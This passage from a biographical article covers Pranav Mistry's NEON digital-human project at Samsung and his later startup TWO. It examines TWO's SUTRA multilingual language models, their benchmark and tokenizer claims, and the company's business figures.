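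He also wanted users to treat a NEON with respect, which he thought impossible if they called it an assistant or an avatar. A NEON would therefore have limits. It could get tired, and its owner would learn to save it for certain conversations, as with a friend. Computer programs don't get tired, so the tiredness would be simulated to make users feel that they were dealing with a person. Mistry said openly that he wanted to create this feeling.

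Mistry expected lonely people to benefit. He told Engadget about an older person who "doesn't want facts read out" but wants a conversation, a kind of "Dear Diary". He compared the bond to the one children have with cartoon characters, who matter to them without being real. Unlike a cartoon character, though, a NEON with Spectra would have remembered a great deal of what people told it.

This made privacy important. STAR Labs promised that NEONs would not share memories with one another, that "no one except you and your NEON" could have access to the conversations, and that all language processing would happen on the user's own device. But the live demonstration needed an extremely powerful PC, and Mistry expected commercial versions to run in the cloud. That is compatible with on-device language processing if the cloud only draws the face. Even then, some information about each conversation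 would have to leave the device, and a bank that used a NEON would presumably want records of what the NEON told customers.

Mistry's answers about deception were weaker. He argued that Core R3 was no threat to the truth because it invented new characters and did not alter recordings of real people. If the company kept to that, it would rule out one kind of deepfake, but an invented newsreader could still read false news, and the first NEONs were modelled on real people. Asked about misuse in the MacSurfer interview, he compared NEON to nuclear technology, which produces both electricity and weapons, and said that it was up to humans how they saw it. He promised restrictions built into the hardware but did not explain what they would restrict.

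Mistry denied that NEONs would take people's jobs. His usual example was news that breaks in the middle of the night, which a NEON could read in 50 Indian languages without anyone waking the presenter. *Samsung's NEON won't take your job but could combat your loneliness* (Matei, 2020) describes the NEON in this example as a backup newsreader. The example supports his claim because few broadcasters would pay 50 presenters to stay up all night. But people already work as bank tellers and hotel concierges, and Mistry was offering NEONs to their employers. Gizmodo Australia saw a healthy business in replacing service workers if the technology ever worked.

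### Leaving Samsung

Mistry announced his departure on Twitter in mid-2021. He said he wanted to take on new challenges and "start something new", gave no other reason, and thanked his colleagues for what they had taught him. The statement on his website lists the Galaxy Watch, Gear VR, AI and robotics among the work he had led or helped create. It does not mention NEON by name, although he had spent his last years at Samsung on it and had said at CES that it was the one cause he could devote his life to.

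He did not say who would take over STAR Labs. He had promised a test version of NEON for the end of 2020, at an event called NEON World, where the company also planned to preview Spectra. Neither the test version nor Spectra is known to have reached the public, and Samsung is not known to have explained what became of the project or the laboratory after he left.

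## TWO and its SUTRA language models (2021 to 2026)

Mistry founded TWO, formally Two Platforms, in July 2021, soon after announcing his departure from Samsung. The company is based in Silicon Valley and has offices in Seoul and Mumbai. Its main backer is Jio Platforms, the digital arm of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. Jio had more than 425 million subscribers when it invested.

Jio paid $15 million for 25% of TWO in February 2022, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Two Platforms Backed by Jio with $15M*. The percentage is "fully diluted", meaning it allows for shares TWO might have to issue later, such as to employees with stock options. The price valued the seven-month-old company at $60 million. The South Korean internet company Naver also invested, and the seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares, totaled $20 million. Inc42 puts the founding in 2022 and the round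 in 2023, but news reports from February 2022 show that both dates are a year late.

### From digital humans to language models

TWO's early plans resembled those Mistry had pursued with NEON. It called itself an "Artificial Reality" company and argued that the next stage of AI, after text and voice, would be visual and interactive. People Matters' *Jio Platforms picks up 25% stake in US-based tech startup TWO* lists AI voice and video calls, digital humans, immersive spaces and lifelike games. Akash Ambani, a director of Jio, said he looked forward to working with TWO on games and the metaverse, a then-fashionable name for shared virtual worlds.

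The company split the work between two early products, GENIE and HALO 2, roughly as NEON had. According to *TWO*, a page on the jobs site Simplify, GENIE personalises chats by retrieving memories of earlier conversations, and HALO 2 generates high-resolution digital characters with matching speech.

TWO also made ZAPPY, a social chatbot app for South Korea. In Asia Economy's *Targeting 81% of the World*, Mistry called it "a friend-like presence that initiates conversations" and said it sometimes answers unpredictably. He said he chose Korea first because it has a single language, which makes collecting data and training a model easier, and because young Koreans are open to new technology.

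ZAPPY then became a source of training data. In a 2024 interview with Analytics India Magazine, *This Akash Ambani-Backed Startup is Building Multilingual LLMs for India*, Mistry said that TWO had Korean data from more than 20 million conversations and could use what people told the chatbot to improve its language models, which he presented as an advantage over competitors. At Samsung, he had promised that only the user and the NEON would have access to their conversations. ZAPPY was a different product from a different company, but people also confide in a friend-like chatbot, and Mistry did not explain in the interview what ZAPPY's users had agreed to.

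By May 2024, 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, TWO had returned to text with a language model called SUTRA. Mistry later told Inc42 that he had spent the company's first two years building computing infrastructure and training models. His account may be true, but the February 2022 announcements were about digital humans and games, so language models were probably a change of direction.

TWO offered several versions of SUTRA to other companies and built two products of its own on it. ChatSUTRA is a free chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Geniya, which was in public testing in May 2024, searches the web and writes an answer, like the American service Perplexity.

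### How SUTRA works

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. Most models learn facts and languages together in a single network, and they are usually trained on far more English than any other language. *SUTRA* (Bendale, Sapienza and colleagues, 2024), a paper that lists Mistry last of its six authors, proposes separating the learning of facts from the learning of languages. It compares this to a person learning another language, who already knows what a dog is and needs only a new word for it.

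SUTRA has three parts. An encoder, built like the first half of a translation program, turns the user's text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The concept model uses these vectors to produce an answer, still as numbers. A decoder then turns the answer into text in the user's language.

The training has three phases:

1. In concept learning, the concept model acquires knowledge and skills from a small set of languages with plenty of data, such as English.
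2. In language learning, which runs in parallel, the encoder and decoder learn to translate among many languages.
3. In language alignment, TWO joins the parts and trains them together, so that words with the same meaning get similar vectors. Before this phase, the English and Hindi words for "umbrella" may have very different vectors. Afterwards they lie close together, and the concept model can use what it learned in one language to answer in the other.

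For much of the material in the second and third phases, TWO used translation software to turn English instructions and answers into other languages. It filtered out poor examples and ended up with more than 100 million training samples.

To save computing power, SUTRA uses a design called a mixture of experts. Some of its layers contain eight smaller networks, the "experts", and a router that chooses two of them for each token. Despite the name, an expert need not specialise in anything a person would recognise as a subject. For an input $x$, the output of the layer is

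$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{7} G(x)_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is its weight. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the two highest and converts them into weights that add up to 1. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} \approx 0.73 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^1}{e^2+e^1} \approx 0.27.$$

The layer adds 73% of the first expert's output to 27% of the second's. The other six experts get a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them. This kind of model can store as much as eight experts can hold, but it uses only two experts' worth of computing for each token.

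In their paper, Bendale and colleagues do not name the languages of the first phase or say how much text and computing power the training took. They also do not give SUTRA's total number of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Mistry told Analytics India Magazine that the models had 56 billion parameters and could run on a single graphics card. However, the dimensions in the paper give only about 11 billion for all the experts in the concept model's 32 layers. The translation parts are unlikely to make up the difference, because Mistry said they were much smaller. The paper may contain a misprint.

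DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, likewise wrote in *Chatbot for Minority Languages* that some details were "either absent or ambiguous", including how the parts fit together.

### The test scores of 2024

TWO's main claim was that SUTRA beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2 by 20 to 30% on MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. TWO used machine translations of the questions for languages other than English. These are the percentages of correct answers that Bendale and colleagues report:

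| Language | SUTRA | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 86 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Hindi | 68 | 71 | 64 | 39 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 67 | 61 | 54 | 35 | 29 |
| Marathi | 69 | 66 | 62 | 32 | 25 |
| Tamil | 67 | 44 | 52 | 30 | 29 |
| Telugu | 68 | 62 | 53 | 32 | 24 |
| Bengali | 68 | 73 | 58 | 36 | 27 |
| Punjabi | 67 | 71 | 55 | 34 | 26 |
| Korean | 67 | 72 | 60 | 51 | 38 |
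| Arabic | 67 | 80 | 60 | 49 | 48 |
| Japanese | 75 | 80 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

If "20 to 30%" means percentage points, the scores support the claim. Across the ten languages other than English, SUTRA led GPT-3.5 by an average of 29 points and Llama 2 by 35. But both were weak models to compare against by May 2024. Llama 2 scored little better than chance in several Indian languages, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 as its best model more than a year earlier.

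The comparison with stronger models is more informative. GPT-4 beat SUTRA in seven of the 11 languages and lost in Gujarati, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. SUTRA beat Llama 3, then Meta's newest model, in every language except English. This was a very good result for a small company, and SUTRA did best in the languages that mattered most to Mistry, Indian languages that larger developers had neglected.

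TWO claimed more for SUTRA than its results supported. In June 2024, the company announced that SUTRA "outperforms other models in Hindi", and it made the same claim for the writer's native Gujarati (Two Platforms, 2024). The paper supports the claim for Gujarati, at least on MMLU, but in Hindi GPT-4 scored three points higher than SUTRA.

SUTRA's scores in languages other than English and Japanese all fall between 67 and 69. A shared concept model would be expected to produce such even scores, so they are some evidence for the design. They are not proof, because the paper does not compare SUTRA with an ordinary model trained on the same data. TWO's large collection of translated conversations could explain much of the improvement, and training on translated text may also have helped SUTRA answer translated questions.

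DeepLearning.AI objected that MMLU covered only 11 of SUTRA's 33 languages. The paper lists 31 that TWO had tested on various tasks, while its abstract mentions "over 50". By any of these counts, most of the languages had no published score. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about whether a model writes natural Tamil or uses the right level of politeness in Korean. Other models' trouble with Korean politeness was one of the reasons for the project.

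### "Hallucination-free"

The paper also calls SUTRA's internet-connected version "hallucination-free". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Searching online can prevent some of these errors, especially about recent events, but the model may still find inaccurate pages or misread what it finds.

The paper's own test undermines the claim. Bendale and colleagues tested SUTRA-Online on questions designed to check whether a model is up to date, and it answered 56% of them correctly. It scored 88.7% on facts that never change but only 47.7% on facts that change within a year or so, for which it most needed the internet. Some of the wrong answers may have been outdated rather than invented, but they would still have misled a user.

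Bendale and colleagues write that SUTRA-Online surpassed its search-connected competitors, but its overall score of 56% only tied with a Google system's, though it beat Perplexity's 52.2%. The comparison also used SUTRA's results from April 2024 and its competitors' from April 2023, so it tested SUTRA against year-old versions of their systems.

### Ten tokens against fifty

Mistry's favourite argument for SUTRA was its low cost. He told Asia Economy in June 2025 that AI companies usually concentrate on making training cheaper, although they train a model once and pay to run it every time somebody uses it. Running costs rise with the number of tokens. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may leave a common English word whole but break a Tamil word into many pieces, which makes the same message slower and more expensive to process in Tamil.

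"If ChatGPT consumes 50 tokens to process the same sentence, SUTRA only needs 10," Mistry said. The 2024 paper has a similar comparison. Its sample text took 20 tokens in Korean with SUTRA and 100 with GPT-4, exactly five to one, and the ratio in Tamil was about eight to one. (The paper also claims a reduction of "80% to 200%", which is impossible, since nothing can shrink by more than 100%.)

By the time of the interview, this comparison was out of date because OpenAI had introduced a much better tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024. DeepLearning.AI reported that SUTRA used only slightly fewer tokens than GPT-4o in Hindi and Korean. Even against the older tokenizer, DeepLearning.AI reported a gap of more than two to one and mentioned none near five to one.

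Researchers outside TWO found SUTRA's tokenizer very good but rarely five times better. Sagar Tamang of Assam Kaziranga University in India ran two small tests. In *Performance Evaluation of Tokenizers in Large Language Models for the Assamese Language* (Tamang, 2024), a sentence from an Assamese novel took 16 tokens with SUTRA and 19 with GPT-4o. *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages* (Tamang, 2024) compared 12 tokenizers in India's 22 official languages. SUTRA's came first or tied for first in 14, though GPT-4o's was slightly better in Hindi. Tamang used one short text per language, and the Sanskrit sample was two words long, so small differences mean little.

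A much larger comparison comes from Krutrim AI, an Indian competitor of TWO. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) reports the average number of tokens per word in a large collection of text. The comparison includes GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose tokenizer is closely related to GPT-4o's.

| Language | SUTRA | GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS tokens for each SUTRA token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.1 |
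| Gujarati | 2.15 | 2.37 | 1.1 |
| Tamil | 2.58 | 3.18 | 1.2 |
| Odia | 2.24 | 6.26 | 2.8 |
| Santali | 2.03 | 13.01 | 6.4 |
| Sindhi | 2.23 | 1.76 | 0.8 |

Of the 22 Indian languages, only Santali shows a gap of five to one or more. The saving is about 6% in Hindi, by far the most widely spoken. Rana and colleagues still call SUTRA's tokenizer "the current best" before theirs, which improves on it by an average of 18%. Their praise is more credible than their criticism because they had strong commercial reasons to rank a rival lower.

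Mistry was right that tokenizers built for English make other languages more expensive to process, and TWO addressed the problem before OpenAI largely caught up. But his figure of 10 against 50 described ChatGPT as it was more than a year earlier.

By March 2026, the Indian company Sarvam had mixture-of-experts models for more than 22 Indian languages, according to Business Today (2026). In May, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) ranked two tokenizers from Sarvam and one from Google as the three most efficient of 11 on a group of Indian languages.

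### Customers, revenue and the search for money

By early 2025 TWO had added more specialised models. SUTRA-R0 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. SUTRA-P0 makes forecasts from series of numbers and does not process language. Analytics India Magazine had described the original SUTRA as built from scratch, but later reported in a headline that another model, SUTRA Dual2L, used Meta's Llama 3.1.

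TWO said ChatSUTRA had attracted more than a million users. Asia Economy reports that it passed that number within a month of its official launch in February 2025, while Inc42 dates the launch to mid-2024. TWO probably released the chatbot in 2024 and relaunched it with the new reasoning model. Neither outlet reports how many people kept using it.

TWO expected most of its income to come from businesses. Mistry told Inc42 in March 2025 that the company had 40 employees and about 20 paying customers, seven of them in India, and wanted only 25 to 30 large clients by the following year. Jio was one of its biggest customers in India, but it also owned a quarter of TWO, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than sales to an unrelated company would be.

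Mistry's statements about money changed considerably during 2025:

| When | Revenue | New investment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $20 million a year expected | Not wanted | Already profitable on operations |
| June 2025 | No figure given | $40–50 million sought | No statement |
| Later, probably late 2025 | $10 million a year | $35–50 million sought | Expected by 2026 |

The last set of figures comes from siliconindia's *Founder of TWO AI Pranav Mistry Wish India to Focus on Next-Gen*, an undated summary of an interview. Simplify credits the same revenue figure to "ET", presumably the Economic Times, and dates it 7 November 2026. The year must be wrong, and is more likely 2025, because siliconindia's summary was already online by January 2026.

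The two revenue figures may not measure the same thing. Inc42 refers to an "annual run rate", which projects current income over a full year and can include one-off projects. The later figure is recurring revenue, which normally counts only continuing contracts. A company can also make an operating profit and still lose money overall. Still, the gap between the expected $20 million and the reported $10 million, together with a new search for investors, suggests that TWO had grown more slowly than Mistry hoped. All the figures came from him or his company.

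In the later interview Mistry also said, "We are not focused on becoming a model company." He said TWO's business was supplying secure systems that large organisations could use, not selling models at a low price per token, and that this had been the plan from the start. But in 2024 TWO had published prices of $1 per million tokens for its best model and $0.75 for its fastest, and had launched rivals to ChatGPT and Perplexity.

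The new description was a reasonable response to repeated price cuts by larger companies. Mistry had been moving towards it since at least March 2025, when he told Inc42 that he wanted TWO to become the Palantir of the East. Palantir is an American company that builds data-analysis systems for governments and large businesses.

Simplify mentions another product, NUMERIC, which appears to combine SUTRA's language models with services for large organisations. The name suggests a link to forecasting, but TWO is not known to have described the product publicly. The company is also not known to have announced a new funding round or a profit in 2026. Simplify listed no open jobs at TWO and estimated that its staff had shrunk by 7% in a year.

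### His views on AI since 2021

Mistry's case for multilingual AI starts from his estimate that about 80% of the world's people do not speak English. He wants them to be able to use AI in their own languages without paying more for worse answers. His argument holds even though his token comparison was out of date, because a model that is cheap to run in Hindi can still give worse answers in Hindi than in English. It is less clear that the solution has to come from a company devoted to such languages, since GPT-4 outperformed SUTRA in Hindi and Bengali in 2024 without having been designed for either.

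He has been generous about competitors, telling Inc42 that India needs many kinds of AI and "not one LLM [large language model] solving it all". He also wanted to work with the Indian government on open-source models that the country could control, although TWO's own models were not open source.

By late 2025 he was urging India to look beyond language models rather than try to catch up with Western chatbots. He argued that the country should develop quantitative models, which find patterns in data such as transactions, weather and traffic, and world models, which learn how an environment behaves to predict what will happen next. He had told Inc42 that chat made up just 5% of what businesses could do with AI and that the larger gains were in workflows and on production lines.

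The 5% was his own estimate, and he was selling a forecasting model when he gave it. But a bank or factory has far more use for accurate predictions than for conversation. India would still face strong competition, because businesses everywhere have used statistical forecasts for decades and the large AI companies are also working on world models.

Mistry is still interested in digital people. He told Asia Economy that real interaction should include voice, facial expressions and gestures. He imagined avatars greeting customers in banks and hospitals and teaching children. TWO has released its own avatar model. In his interviews with Analytics India Magazine, Inc42 and Asia Economy, he did not discuss the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it.
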